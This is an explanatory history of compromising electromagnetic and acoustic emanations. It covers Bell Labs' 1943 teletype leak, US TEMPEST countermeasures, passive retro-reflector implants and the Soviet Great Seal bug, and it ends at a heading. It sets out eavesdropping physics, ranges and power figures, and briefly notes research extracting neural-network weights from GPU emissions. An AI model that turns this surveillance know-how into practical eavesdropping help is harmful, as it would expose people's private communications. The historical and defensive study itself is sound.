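# How states have collected compromising emanations and planted implants, from the 1940s to the NSA's retro-reflectors

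## What compromising emanations are and how they can be collected

A compromising emanation is an unintended signal from equipment that reveals the information the equipment is processing. It may be a radio wave, a ripple on a power cable, a magnetic field, a sound or a flicker of light. The equipment may be a typewriter, computer, screen or cipher machine, which encrypts and decrypts messages. Someone has to intercept and analyze the signal before it discloses anything, according to *compromising emanations*, an entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency.

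The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects those of the US government, gave the problem of compromising emanations the cover name TEMPEST. ATIS's *TEMPEST*, a telecommunications glossary entry, defines the name as the investigation, study and control of these emanations. Besides listening for signals that equipment gives off unintentionally, states have planted devices to create or strengthen a signal and aimed radio beams at buildings to draw one out. The known cases begin in the 1940s, and what the public knows about them comes from declassified agency histories, a memoir and leaked documents.

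### Why a switching circuit gives away its data

Mid-century teletypewriters and cipher machines used relays, which are electromagnetic switches. Current through a relay's coil creates a magnetic field, which pulls a metal arm that closes a contact. When the current stops, the field collapses and the contact opens again. Each change of current disturbs the fields around the wire, and part of that disturbance travels away as a short burst of radio energy. A steady current produces no burst, so the bursts come when the relay changes state, which in a machine that handles text happens in response to the text.

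A teletypewriter character consists of five on-off elements, with a relay for each. Crypto Museum's *TEMPEST* explains that the relays did not switch at quite the same moment, so an observer could reconstruct the character from the spikes they produced. Engineers later modified the machines so that all the relays operated together and produced a single spike. But according to NSA's *TEMPEST*, an internal article from 1972 that the agency partly released in 2007, the size of the spike still changed with the character, and analysts could still read the character quickly.

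A data line on a circuit board behaves in much the same way, though it has no moving parts. Each time its voltage steps between two levels, current flows to charge or discharge the line, and a sharp step spreads its energy over a wide band of radio frequencies. Kuhn points out in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* that the width of the band helps an eavesdropper, who can pick up the impulses in a part of the spectrum where no broadcaster is transmitting.

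Repetition also helps an eavesdropper, because a display redraws the same picture many times a second. If the eavesdropper records N copies of the picture signal and adds them in step, the wanted voltage grows N-fold while the random noise voltage grows only by the square root of N, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 log₁₀ N decibels. Kuhn averaged 12 frames, which take 160 milliseconds to record and give an improvement of about 11 decibels, and recovered text from a laptop 10 metres away through three plasterboard walls. A teletype message normally passes through the machine only once, so an eavesdropper cannot average repeated copies and needs a stronger signal or a closer position.

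### The routes out of the machine

The 1972 article gives rough ranges for radio, conduction and sound. A figure for magnetic fields appears in *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973), the text of lectures that David Boak gave to NSA interns and other employees in 1966.

| Route | How the signal leaves | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Through the air, from contacts, relays and other components | Half a mile (800 m) or more in some cases |
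| Conduction | Along power, signal and telephone lines, or water pipes | A mile (1.6 km) or more |
| Sound | From keys, relays and other moving parts | Normally only inside the room; hundreds of feet with a direct line to the machine |
| Magnetic field | From coils and wires carrying a changing current | About 30 feet (9 m), by Boak's estimate |
| Light | From screens and indicator lamps | No figure in the 1972 article |

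The half-mile range for radio is far from typical. Boak told his students that ordinary teletypewriters without special protection were quite difficult to exploit much beyond 200 feet (60 m) through free space. The long ranges came from equipment such as the Flexowriter, an automatic electric typewriter that could also punch tape and cards. Testers could read it from as far away as 3,200 feet (almost 1 km). Five machines of the same model might radiate at five different frequencies and strengths, and a single machine's emanations changed from day to day with the humidity and the wear on its contacts, so a collector could not measure one machine at home and assume that the target would match it. Screens later proved less secure than most other office equipment. In a 1981 sequel to Boak's lectures, NSA described testers who recovered fully legible screen contents in real time from hundreds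 of yards away.

Conduction begins when a signal jumps from the circuit to a nearby wire or pipe, which carries it through walls that would weaken a radio wave. Signals can also leak through the power supply. In rotor machines, which encrypt with turning wired wheels, the voltage on the power line fluctuated with the number of rotors moving, and an observer could use these small fluctuations to follow the machine's workings.

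Sound is easy to block, but a microphone inside the room can record it easily. According to the 1972 article, a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil a recording made from outside. Ordinary acoustic tiles helped a microphone inside the room by cutting echoes. The listener could still be far away. Boak played his class a recording of the small keyboard of the KL-15, an NSA device, in which each key had its own acoustic signature. The machine had stood a few feet from a telephone at Fort Meade, and the engineers had made the recording from another handset about 25 miles away.

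*Optical TEMPEST* (2018) notes that the 1972 definition covered radio and acoustic radiation, and that military and academic researchers have since added optical and thermal leakage, among other channels. Crypto Museum also lists vibration through the ground or structure. The 1972 article has a heading for this, "Seismics", but the NSA redacted the text under it.

### Why unbreakable encryption does not prevent the leak

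Encryption protects a message after it leaves the machine. Before that, the machine has to handle the plaintext, the message in readable form. The clearest example is the one-time tape, which combines each on-off element of the message with an element of a random key:

c = p ⊕ k

Here p is the plaintext element, k the key element and c the element sent over the line. The symbol ⊕ means c is 1 if p and k differ and 0 if they match. If the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused, c is as likely to be 0 as 1 whatever the value of p. An eavesdropper who has only c then learns nothing about the content, however much computing power is available. But the machine still has to take in p through a physical circuit, and an eavesdropper who detects the circuit's switching can recover p without breaking the cipher. Bell Labs engineers discovered this kind of leak in 1943 in the 131-B2,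 a device that combined the message with the key.

NSA worried more about emanations that revealed the internal workings of a cipher machine than about those that revealed plaintext. They could help an opponent reconstruct the machine's key, which would expose every other message encrypted with it.

Designers try to keep red circuits, which carry classified plaintext, physically and electrically apart from black circuits, which carry only encrypted or unclassified signals. Boak observed that the distinction becomes hazy inside a cipher machine, where plaintext goes in and cipher text comes out. He said a trace of the plaintext might get into the transmitter along with the cipher text, or slightly distort the shape or timing of the cipher signal. The trace would then travel as far as the transmission did, so an opponent could record it from a laboratory at home. NSA had collected samples of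 American cipher transmissions for several years to look for such traces, but Boak knew of no proven case in operational traffic.

### Passive collection, implants and illumination

With that possible exception, these techniques depend on close access, meaning that someone or something has to be near the target or to have touched it. The methods differ in what has to be near the target and what has to go inside it.

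Passive collection means recording what equipment gives off, without sending a signal at it or putting anything in it. The collector needs only an antenna and receiver within radio range, or a connection to a wire that runs out of the building, though sound usually requires a microphone in the room. Only the listening post itself can give a radio listener away. However, the collector has to work with whatever signal the equipment emits. Boak thought the work extremely difficult and often dangerous, because it required a covert post close to the installation and equipment small enough to carry, which was less sensitive than a laboratory receiver.

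An implant is a device hidden in equipment or a building to capture information and send it out. An implant with its own transmitter can read a data line directly and send a clean, deliberate signal, so the collector doesn't have to rely on the machine's faint leakage. But someone must first plant it, and a receiver must be within radio range. According to *Reflecthernet* (Granier, Davy and colleagues, 2026), such an implant also needs power, takes up space and sends a radio signal that makes it easy to detect.

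Illumination, which NSA papers also call flooding, means aiming a radio beam at a target so that the reflected beam carries information back. In principle the target can be an unmodified machine, because a contact that opens and closes can change how the attached wiring reflects radio waves. It is hard to tell from the 1972 article how well this worked in practice, because NSA also blanked out the text on flooding. A 1990s NSA regulation uses a separate name, TEAPOT, for the study and control of emanations that an adversary deliberately induces or provokes.

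The collector can get a more dependable reflection by planting a retro-reflector, an implant that sends no signal of its own but imprints data on a radio beam aimed at it from outside. Wakabayashi, Maruyama and colleagues (2018), in *A Feasibility Study of Radio-frequency Retroreflector Attack*, describe one that consists of a transistor and a wire that serves as an antenna. The physics is that of any antenna with something connected to it. The share of the incoming wave that it reflects depends on the reflection coefficient

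Γ = (Z_load − Z*_ant) / (Z_load + Z_ant)

where Z_ant is the impedance of the antenna (its resistance to alternating current, including phase effects), the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and Z_load is the impedance of whatever sits across the antenna's terminals. If the two match, Γ is 0 and the implant reflects nothing. If the terminals are open, Γ is 1 and it reflects the whole signal. The data line switches the transistor on for a 1 and off for a 0, which changes Z_load and therefore Γ, and the returning beam changes in step with the data. Real implants never reach the two ideal values. Their signal is a small ripple on top of a much larger reflection from the surroundings, mixed with radio energy that passes straight from the transmitter to the receiver.

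Granier and colleagues built a retro-reflector from two diodes and two resistors and hid it in a network cable between a laptop and a small computer. They recovered one direction of the traffic from 3 metres away in an ordinary office, with a clear line of sight and about 20 milliwatts of radio power. Fewer than one in ten bits were wrong. The link carried 125 million symbols a second, while earlier published attacks of this kind on digital links had reached about 2 million.

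Such an implant can be installed at the factory, during distribution or on a brief visit, and nobody has to return to it. It needs no power supply and emits no signal until the beam reaches it, so inspectors looking only for hidden transmitters would miss it. But the collector needs a transmitter and a receiver within range, and the target can detect the beam while it is on.

### How distance weakens the signal

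A passive signal spreads out as it travels. In free space, at distance d from a source of power P, the energy covers a sphere of area 4πd², so each square metre receives a power of P/(4πd²). Doubling the distance cuts that power to a quarter.

Walls and floors usually weaken the signal further. In one model that Kuhn cites for a typical office floor, received power at 900 MHz falls with roughly the 3.3rd power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves about a tenth. Corridors can have the opposite effect, because their walls guide the wave. A good antenna recovers some of the loss. Kuhn calculates that six small directional antennas would collect about 40 times the power of an antenna that receives equally from all directions. They would sit in a frame little more than a metre across, which would fit behind a window or in a van. In free space, the added power extends the range about sixfold.

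The inverse-square rule holds only in the far field, beyond a distance of about 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ the wavelength. Closer in, the fields are more complicated and a probe can pick up much finer detail. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured emanations in both regions from graphics processors, the chips that run many AI models. With a probe right at the chip, they extracted some of a small image-recognition network's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They also detected leakage from a graphics card running a language model, through glass and at a distance of 100 centimetres, but their work on weights at that distance was exploratory.

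A reflected beam weakens on the way to the target and again on the way back. If one antenna both sends and receives, the returning power is

P_r = P_t G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

where P_t is the transmitted power, G the gain of the antenna, R the distance and σ a measure of how strongly the implant reflects. Because of the R⁴, doubling the distance cuts the return sixteen-fold. Granier and colleagues work this out for their own equipment: moving from 3 to 6 metres would take 16 times the power, or roughly 320 milliwatts. By the same rule, 30 metres would take 10,000 times the original power, about 200 watts.

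Under the fourth-power rule, the reflected signal weakens quickly with distance, but the collector can compensate by transmitting more power. This isn't possible in passive collection, because nobody outside can increase the leakage of an unmodified machine. The transmitter and receiver can also be in different places. The received power then falls with the square of each one's distance from the target, so doubling only the receiver's distance cuts it to a quarter. Too much transmitted power, however, can overload the receiver and drown out the faint reflection.

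## The Bell Labs discovery of teletype leakage and the first US countermeasures

The American record of compromising emanations begins in 1943 with engineers who were testing their own company's product. The people who ran the tests that followed had the equipment in front of them and could check their results, so they were able to record distances, recovery rates and many remedies that failed. Their tests give no evidence that an enemy ever read American traffic from such emanations.

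### What the mixer did

The machine was the 131-B2, a mixing device that Bell Telephone rented and sold to the US military during the Second World War. In the one-time tape system, it combined the message from a teletypewriter with the random key from a paper tape. Some stations replaced the key tape with SIGTOT, a machine that generated key with rotors and fed it into the same kind of mixer. Boak called these two arrangements the backbone of secure teletypewriter communications for the Army and Navy.

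Boak wrote the five elements of a teletypewriter character as pluses and minuses, which combine so that two like signs give a plus and two unlike signs give a minus. The letter A is ++−−−. If the key at that moment is −+−+−, the mixer sends −++−+, the code for P. The receiving station applies the same key by the same rule and gets ++−−− back. An eavesdropper on the line sees only the P, which could stand for any of the 32 possible characters. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, proved during the war that the method is unbreakable if used correctly, as Crypto Museum recounts.

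Boak named the bank of relays that formed the elements of each character as a prime source of the radiation. To encrypt an A, the machine first had to set up ++−−− in its circuits. The leaked pulses represented this five-element signal before encryption, according to Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *The Origin of TEMPEST*. Slight differences in the relays' timing let an observer read the elements one by one from the spikes and recover the letter without the key.

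### The Varick Street test

Bell Labs was running one of these mixers in a laboratory when a researcher happened to notice that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped. He examined the spikes more closely and found that he could read the message from them. The distance was at least 30 feet (9 m), according to *Cold War I*, an official U.S. Department of Defense history of NSA and its predecessors.

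Bell had sold the machine as secure, so it reported the leak to the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch. The officers doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny pulses outside a laboratory. In Boak's retelling, they replied that there was a war on, that they could not halt encrypted communications over a laboratory curiosity, and that Bell should prove the danger if it was real.

The Signal Corps encrypted and decrypted messages at a cryptocenter on Varick Street in New York. The Bell engineers moved into a building across the street, about 80 feet (24 m) away, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they produced about 75 percent of the plaintext the center had been processing. Boak told his students that NSA had rarely seen such fast work since.

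The result was hard to dismiss because the engineers had worked from outside the building, in a city, on the output of a working office. But they had an advantage that an enemy might lack, since they had their own 131-B2 and had already studied its spikes. Boak explained in another lecture that someone who has tested a machine thoroughly in a laboratory knows where in the spectrum its emissions escape and can tune the intercept equipment to match. He gave this as one reason for keeping cipher machines classified, even though their security was supposed to rest on the keys alone.

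His account of the test leaves out the antenna, the frequencies and the number of machines running, so readers can't work out how much farther away the engineers could have gone. NSA's later attempts to recover intelligence from American installations under field conditions seem to have gone less smoothly. Boak concluded from them that any success an adversary had would be fragmentary and expensive, and in most places risky.

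### Three remedies and a machine nobody wanted

The Signal Corps asked Bell Labs to investigate the leak and modify the mixer. In about six months, the engineers identified three effects (radiation through space, conduction along wires, and magnetic fields) and suggested three ways to suppress them.

Shielding surrounds the source with a barrier that holds in radio waves and magnetic fields. Filtering places a circuit on each power or signal line to block unwanted frequencies. Masking covers the signal with deliberate electrical noise.

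All three methods were difficult because the leak could appear almost anywhere in the spectrum, from nearly zero frequency up to the gigahertz range. A shield had to stop a great variety of signals. A filter had to be nearly perfect, which made it big, heavy and expensive, and on a signal line it also had to pass the cipher signal while blocking any traces of plaintext. Noise covering the whole spectrum was difficult to generate and likely to interfere with other users of the radio bands. Boak mentioned herringbone patterns on nearby television sets and interruptions to aircraft beacons.

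Bell went ahead with shielding and filtering and built a modified mixer, the 131-A-1. The Signal Corps rejected it after one look. Bell had to practically encapsulate the machine to contain the signals, which made it hard to cool. Technicians found it extremely difficult to maintain, and operators could not easily reach the controls. The Signal Corps had also hoped for a kit that it could send to the field, but every mixer would have had to come back for rebuilding.

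The Signal Corps fell back on warning commanders about the problem and advising them to control a zone about 100 feet (30 m) in diameter around their communications centers, so that nobody could set up a receiver inside it. A zone of that diameter would extend only about 50 feet from its center, well short of the 80 feet at which Bell had just read three-quarters of the traffic. The U.S. Department of Defense history describes the zone more loosely as a 100-foot area, so the Signal Corps may have meant 100 feet in each direction. Even that would have been only 20 feet more than the distance at Varick Street.

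### Forgotten, then found again in 1951

American cryptologists then dropped the matter for about seven years. The war ended, most of the people involved returned to civilian life, and the files were stored, scattered or destroyed. The Germans had also known how to obtain plaintext at close range. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, the Soviet Union was using the technique by the 1950s and very likely learned it from captured Germans. Boak saw another clue in the radio interference limits the Soviets published in 1954, which were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors or diathermy machines (which heat body tissue with electricity), although teletypewriters produced much less interference to begin with.

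In 1951 a CIA technician working with the same 131-B2 mixer rediscovered the leak, this time along a wire. The CIA told the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), NSA's predecessor, that it had read plaintext about a quarter of a mile (400 m) down the signal line, and asked whether AFSA was interested. A guarded zone offers little protection against this kind of leak because the line runs out of the zone. Engineers quickly built filters for the power and signal lines and installed them on the mixers. The filters worked fairly well, but they had no effect on what the machines radiated through the air.

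For that, AFSA issued a rule to all US signals-intelligence organizations, which intercept foreign communications and have highly secret traffic of their own. Each had to do one of the following:

- control a zone of 200 feet (60 m) in all directions around its cryptocenter;
- run at least ten teletypewriter devices at the same time;
- obtain a waiver on the ground of operational necessity.

Some ordinary military communicators adopted similar rules. Boak's text tentatively dates AFSA's letter "Nov. 1953?", but NSA had replaced AFSA a year earlier, so the letter is probably somewhat older.

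NSA admitted in its 1972 article that the figure of 200 feet was "quite arbitrary". AFSA had no hard evidence that interception became impractical at that distance. It had picked the largest zone that it thought most stations could maintain, knowing that interception from the edge of that zone would be exceedingly difficult with the instruments of the time. Under the inverse-square rule for free space, moving a receiver from 80 feet to 200 feet cuts the power it collects to about 16 percent. A good directional antenna can make up that loss, so 200 feet should not be taken as the maximum range of interception.

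The ten-machine option was a cheap form of masking, in which each machine's noise was supposed to hide the others' signals. A later test at the Naval Security Station in Washington, where NSA had its communications-security offices, showed that this didn't protect a machine whose signal was much stronger than the rest. NSA parked a van full of receivers near the building, and the crew picked up a jumble of signals from dozens of machines. Most of them faded as the van drew away, but one machine, an automatic typewriter called a Justowriter, was still readable from the far side of the parking lot, about 600 feet (180 m) away. The testers estimated that its signal carried as far as American University, about three blocks off.

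### Why one spike was nearly as bad as five

While some engineers dealt with the 131-B2, others began checking every other cipher machine in the inventory and found that all of them radiated. Progress was very slow, partly because NSA's communications-security engineers at first had no staff or facilities for the work. They had to borrow radio receivers and recorders from colleagues who collected foreign signals, until those colleagues became too overloaded to help.

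Making all five relays fire together was one of the more promising ideas of these years. It removed the differences in timing, but the size of the combined spike still changed with the character. The NSA papers give no reason for this, though a simple model is enough to suggest one. Suppose that a relay operates for each plus and stays still for each minus, and that relay number i adds a pulse of height hᵢ. The height of the combined spike is then

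H = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + p₄h₄ + p₅h₅

where pᵢ is 1 for a plus and 0 for a minus. For the letter A, ++−−−, the height is h₁ + h₂. For R, −+−+−, it is h₂ + h₄.

If the five relays were identical, A and R would look the same because both have two pluses, and the analyst would learn only how many pluses a character contained. The 32 characters would fall into six groups, of 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1, and the analyst would have to choose within a group from context. Even this would break the one-time tape's guarantee of secrecy. But real relays always differ slightly in their coils, contacts and wiring, which makes h₁ + h₂ differ from h₂ + h₄, so a sensitive receiver can tell A from R by height alone.

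The engineers tried to remove this difference with a "balanced" ten-wire system, in which every character was meant to produce the same signal. Presumably each of the five wires had a partner that carried the opposite element, so that one wire of each pair would always be active. That works only if the two wires in every pair radiate equally and keep doing so as the contacts wear. Boak said this balance was impractical to achieve and maintain. NSA also tried hydraulic mechanisms in place of electrical ones, but gave them up as too cumbersome.

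### Two more leaks

Work on the fourth leak on NSA's list began with a chance remark about noise. In the late 1940s Ryon Page, a cryptologist, was walking with a colleague past the cryptocenter at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking headquarters in Virginia, when he heard a rotor machine clunking inside. He wondered how secure such a machine would be if an outsider could tell which rotors were stepping, or how many, since an opponent has to work out the rotors' movements as part of an attack. Analysts studied the question, concluded that the effect would be bad, and filed their assessments away.

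The question came up again after 1951, when engineers tested the rotor machines for radiation. They found that voltage fluctuations on the power line revealed some of what Page had worried about, an effect NSA named power-line modulation. The engineers tried to isolate the machines from the line with different batteries and motor-generators, but had little success.

The sound of the machines was not studied closely for several more years, because electromagnetic leaks were more common and seemed to travel much farther. When NSA did study it, in about 1955, it found that an ordinary microphone in the room was enough to exploit it. The microphones that Americans kept finding in their embassies in Eastern Europe could therefore have been meant to pick up the machines as well as conversations.

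Boak recalled that managers in this period complained that the engineers kept finding new leaks instead of fixing the ones they already knew about. He admitted that attack was the more exciting job.

### Turning down the voltage

The Naval Research Laboratory made the first large improvement in late 1956, when its engineers stopped trying to trap the signal and weakened it at the source. Their new keyer, the part that switches the signal on and off, ran the critical components of a teletypewriter circuit at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120, with currents in microamperes instead of milliamperes.

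In free space, the strength of a radiated field is proportional to the voltage that drives it and inversely proportional to distance. Cutting the voltage sixty-fold, say from 120 to 2, should therefore cut the range roughly sixty-fold, from half a mile (800 m) to 44 feet (13 m). NSA built several hundred one-time tape mixers with the new circuit and modest shielding and filtering. Signals that had been theoretically exploitable at about half a mile were now undetectable beyond 20 feet (6 m).

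NSA put the circuit into all its later cipher equipment, starting with the KW-26, an electronic key generator that entered service in 1957. Later Navy teletypewriters combined shielding and filtering with six-volt signals, according to Navy Radio's *US Navy Teletype Equipment and Emanations Security*.

Communications staff were less pleased. They accepted that low voltages worked in a simple setup with everything close together, but expected failures when the attached equipment was farther away or the signals had to pass through switchboards. NSA gave way and built the KW-26 and several other machines to run at either high or low voltage. Almost all installations were then set up without full suppression. Boak conceded that this included CRITICOM, the network for urgent intelligence reports, which NSA controlled more than any other.

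Older equipment was a bigger obstacle. The government owned tens of thousands of teletypewriters and other accessories from commercial suppliers, and refitting them cost far more than designing a new machine that didn't leak.

### The first government-wide policies

According to the fuller text of Boak's lectures, which the US government released in 2015, a military communications board under the Joint Chiefs of Staff turned these technical fixes into a policy for all the armed services in 1958. Its stated objective was that the military would not process classified information on equipment that radiated beyond the area a typical installation could physically control, which the board set at 50 feet (15 m).

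Boak called the 50-foot figure somewhat arbitrary too. AFSA's earlier 200-foot rule had told stations how much ground to guard around whatever machines they had, whereas the 1958 policy gave designers a limit to build to. An NSA document called NAG-1 set out how to test a machine against that limit. It specified which measurements to make and how sensitive the instruments had to be, and it provided curves to compare the results with. If a signal exceeded the curves, the tester had to assume that someone could detect it beyond 50 feet, and the machine needed more suppression.

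The policy had no deadline, no budget and no order of priority. Individual commands had to fund it themselves, and it competed with everything else they wanted to buy.

Canada and the United Kingdom adopted the same policy in 1959. That year, the first US National Communications Security Plan divided the work of investigating and correcting the problem among NSA, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the CIA and the State Department. It was also the first plan to make explicit that the problem extended beyond cipher machines to any equipment that processed classified information, including computers.

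In 1960 the US Communications Security Board, which set policy across the government, created a permanent committee on compromising emanations. Its first assignment was the Flexowriter, the automatic typewriter that testers had read from 3,200 feet. On the committee's recommendation, the board banned existing Flexowriters from classified work overseas. Inside the United States, offices could use them only for information classified as Confidential, the lowest level, and only with a security zone of 400 feet (120 m). In field tests, testers had typically read these machines from more than 1,000 feet, more than twice the distance the zone covered.

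Most users could not manage even this. The Navy got about a quarter of the money it requested to develop a replacement. Agencies could apply for waivers or put the machine in a shielded enclosure, but most could not afford the fixes. The CIA and others stopped using their Flexowriters, while most signals-intelligence sites kept using theirs under waivers.

A shielded enclosure surrounds a whole room with metal, so operators can reach the controls and designers don't have to encapsulate every device. The CIA built the first one that blocked both sound and radio waves. It was extremely heavy and was nicknamed the "Meat Locker". People objected that working in a windowless steel box would give them claustrophobia. The Atomic Energy Commission eventually bought more than 50 enclosures for its computers, and NSA spent $134,000 on one to protect most of the equipment that produced its keys and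 codes.

The committee meanwhile spent two years drafting a policy and clearing it with about 22 agencies. The policy would bind every department and set a deadline for getting rid of unsuppressed equipment. In December 1964, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara signed the directive to carry it out. Each agency then had to write its own orders, though Boak said most had followed the policy's intent for some years, as far as their skills and budgets allowed. NSA's own order took effect in June 1966, 23 years after the Bell Labs discovery.

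## The Great Seal bug in the US ambassador's residence

On 4 August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador, Averell Harriman, a carved wooden Great Seal of the United States in which Soviet intelligence had hidden a microphone. The seal hung in Spaso House, the ambassador's residence, until the State Department discovered the microphone in 1952, according to *Learning from the Enemy*, an NSA history (Maneki 2012). The microphone gave off nothing until someone aimed a radio beam at it, whereas the Bell Labs engineers on Varick Street two years earlier had needed only a receiver, because the machines across the street radiated unaided.

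The bug captured speech, not signals from typewriters, cipher machines or other equipment, so it did not exploit compromising emanations. It is relevant here as the first well-documented use of illumination.

### How speech changed the beam

The FBI examined the device in 1952 and wrote a technical report, which it declassified in 2019. Reuvers and Simons (2015), in *The Great Seal Bug*, use its drawings to explain the construction. The bug was a silver-plated copper cylinder 24 mm across and 19 mm long, with an antenna about 23 cm long sticking out of its side. It weighed 31 grams and had no battery, wires or electronic components. It worked as follows:

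1. Sound entered through tiny holes in the wood under the eagle's beak and reached a metal membrane 6.35 micrometres thick, which closed one end of the cylinder.
2. Behind the membrane stood a flat disc on an adjustable post. Membrane and disc together formed a capacitor, whose capacitance depended on the gap between them.
3. The cylinder was a resonant cavity, a hollow metal chamber in which radio waves of a particular frequency build up strongly. When the Soviets aimed a beam of about that frequency at the house, the antenna fed some of its energy into the cavity and radiated part of it back out.
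4. Speech made the membrane vibrate. The gap changed, the cavity's resonant frequency moved slightly away from the beam's frequency and back, and the strength of the returning signal rose and fell with the voice.
5. A receiver outside turned these changes in strength back into sound, much as an AM radio does.

A cavity of this kind behaves like a circuit with inductance L and capacitance C, which resonates at

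f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

If the gap d between the membrane and the disc accounts for all the capacitance C, then C is proportional to 1/d, and a small movement Δd changes the frequency by Δf/f ≈ Δd/(2d). One report that Reuvers and Simons cite gives a gap of 230 micrometres. A movement of 23 nanometres, a ten-thousandth of that gap, would then shift a resonance at 1,700 MHz by about 85 kHz. The real shift would be smaller because other parts of the cavity add capacitance. Army engineers who built a copy put the membrane 25 micrometres from the disc and reported excellent sensitivity. At that distance, the same movement has about nine times the effect.

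Like the transistor in a modern retro-reflector, the membrane varied the load on the antenna, but it did so smoothly, following the speaker's voice.

### The dispute over the frequency

Published figures for the bug's operating frequency differ by a factor of five. The FBI's equipment was unsuitable above 400 MHz, so its laboratory borrowed instruments from the National Bureau of Standards for a day and found that the bug worked between 1,650 and 1,800 MHz. By November 1952 the FBI was telling other agencies that the frequency was 1,700 MHz. *SATYR* (2010), a blog entry on the British investigation, gives 330 MHz.

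A third theory, which Graham Brooker and Jairo Gomez put forward in a 2013 journal article, is that the Soviets transmitted at about 567 MHz and the cavity returned a signal at three times that frequency. This would have let a receiver tuned to 1,700 MHz filter out the powerful 567 MHz beam. But to triple the frequency, the cavity would need a component that responds nonlinearly, such as an oxidized contact, and Reuvers and Simons object that such a component's behaviour would have been hard to predict or reproduce. The FBI report confirms that the signal came back at the same frequency as the transmitted beam.

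The antenna's length supports the FBI's figure. The laboratory described the antenna as one and a half wavelengths long, which for 22.8 cm means a wavelength of 15.2 cm and a frequency of about 1,970 MHz. A typical 10 percent correction for effects at the ends of a real antenna lowers that to about 1,780 MHz. The same rod is a quarter of a wavelength long at almost exactly 330 MHz, so the lower figure may have come from someone who measured the antenna and assumed it was a quarter-wave antenna, the most common design. The FBI had to replace a ruptured membrane, which could have altered the gap and moved the resonance a little, but could hardly have moved it from 330 to 1,700 MHz.

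The Soviets' beam and the signal the bug returned shared a frequency, so the Soviets had to keep the beam from drowning out the returned signal. There is no record of how they did this, but they could have used separate directional antennas for sending and receiving, and subtracted a weakened copy of the transmitted signal at the receiver.

### Why the sweeps failed and how Bezjian found it

ASIS's *A Trojan Seal* (2010) quotes the memoirs of George Kennan, who became ambassador in 1952, as saying that American diplomats had long assumed most walls in Moscow contained microphones. Kennan was particularly suspicious because Soviet workers had just redecorated Spaso House, and he asked for repeated sweeps for hidden devices.

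Sweepers looked for wires and listened for transmitters, and this bug had neither. NSA's *Cold War* (2021), a museum page, calls the microphone "virtually impossible to detect" with the beam off. That holds for the methods of the time, but a searcher could also have opened the carving or supplied a beam. Within a month of the discovery, the Naval Research Laboratory had assembled a kit to supply one, with transmitters covering most of the range from 65 to 3,000 MHz, a sound source to shake the membrane and a special receiver. Anyone monitoring the bug would notice such a search, so sweepers did better to leave the transmitter off and wait for the eavesdroppers to switch on theirs.

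The beam had already given the operation away. In 1951 a British radio operator monitoring Soviet military aircraft heard the voice of the British air attaché in Moscow. An engineer sent from London reported strong radio signals but found no microphone. Soon afterwards an American also picked up a conversation, which seemed to come from Spaso House. Joseph Bezjian, a State Department security technician, searched the residence with a colleague and found nothing.

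Bezjian suspected that the Soviets had known about the search and removed or silenced their devices. In September 1952 he returned as a house guest, with his instruments sent separately. Kennan dictated an unclassified text to his secretary as if it were important, while Bezjian moved through the house with a crystal-video receiver, which picks up strong signals over a wide band without tuning. The signal led him to a corner of the ambassador's study. According to a reconstruction by the news site The Correspondent, based on Kennan's memoirs and State Department accounts, he took down the seal and broke into the wall behind it with a hammer before turning to the seal itself. He slept with the device under his pillow that night to keep it from being stolen.

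The State Department's official history dates the bug's discovery to 12 September. Reuvers and Simons prefer 10 September, because an internal FBI memo from the 11th already discusses it. Schumaker's *Before Havana Syndrome, There Was Moscow Signal* gives 1951, perhaps through confusion with the British interception. Dates for the gift range from 1944 to 1948.

### Its designer and what the Soviets learned

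Lev Termen, known in the West as Leon Theremin, designed the bug. He had also invented the electronic instrument that bears his name. He lived in the United States from 1927 until 1938. After he returned to the Soviet Union, the authorities imprisoned him and put him to work in a secret laboratory of the Gulag, the Soviet camp system.

Termen may not have been the first to think of such a microphone. Winfield Koch, an engineer at the American company RCA, had applied for a patent on one in September 1938. RCA also made Termen's musical instrument, so Termen could have heard of Koch's idea before he left the United States. Reuvers and Simons doubt that he did, since he connected the antenna to the cavity in a different and more difficult way than the patent proposed.

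Nobody outside Russia knows how much the bug picked up. It was in the house for seven years, but the Soviets turned the beam on only when they wanted to listen, and no public log shows how often they did. George Marshall, the secretary of state, used the room as a temporary office during a conference in 1947, and the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer wrote that Marshall discussed policy towards the Soviet Union within range of the microphone. According to The Correspondent, a Soviet participant later spoke of "specific and very important information". But diplomats who expected to be bugged may have held their most sensitive conversations elsewhere.

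The distance to the transmitter is no better documented. CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* places the source of the beam in a parked car, while NSA places it in a van. Reuvers and Simons think a nearby building is more likely, because a vehicle that kept returning for seven years would have attracted attention. The FBI's test showed that the bug worked at 75 feet (23 m) but did not establish its maximum range. The device carried the serial number 11, so the Soviets had probably made others.

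### Lodge shows it to the Security Council

The US government kept the discovery quiet, partly to gain time for research and partly, by the CIA's account, to use it as political leverage. But in March 1953 the *Washington Evening Star* described a listening device in the Great Seal, activated by a radio beam, and added that the British had found a similar one in their ambassador's office. Few other newspapers took up the story.

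On 1 May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory and then asked the UN Security Council to condemn the United States. On 26 May, the fourth day of the debate, the US ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, opened a replica of the carving in front of the council and showed where the microphone had been. The council rejected the Soviet resolution by 7 votes to 2. Lodge's display can't be shown to have changed any votes, but it made the bug famous. By then the CIA had helped put a bug of the same general kind in a Soviet embassy, which Lodge did not mention.

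### SATYR and the question of who solved the puzzle

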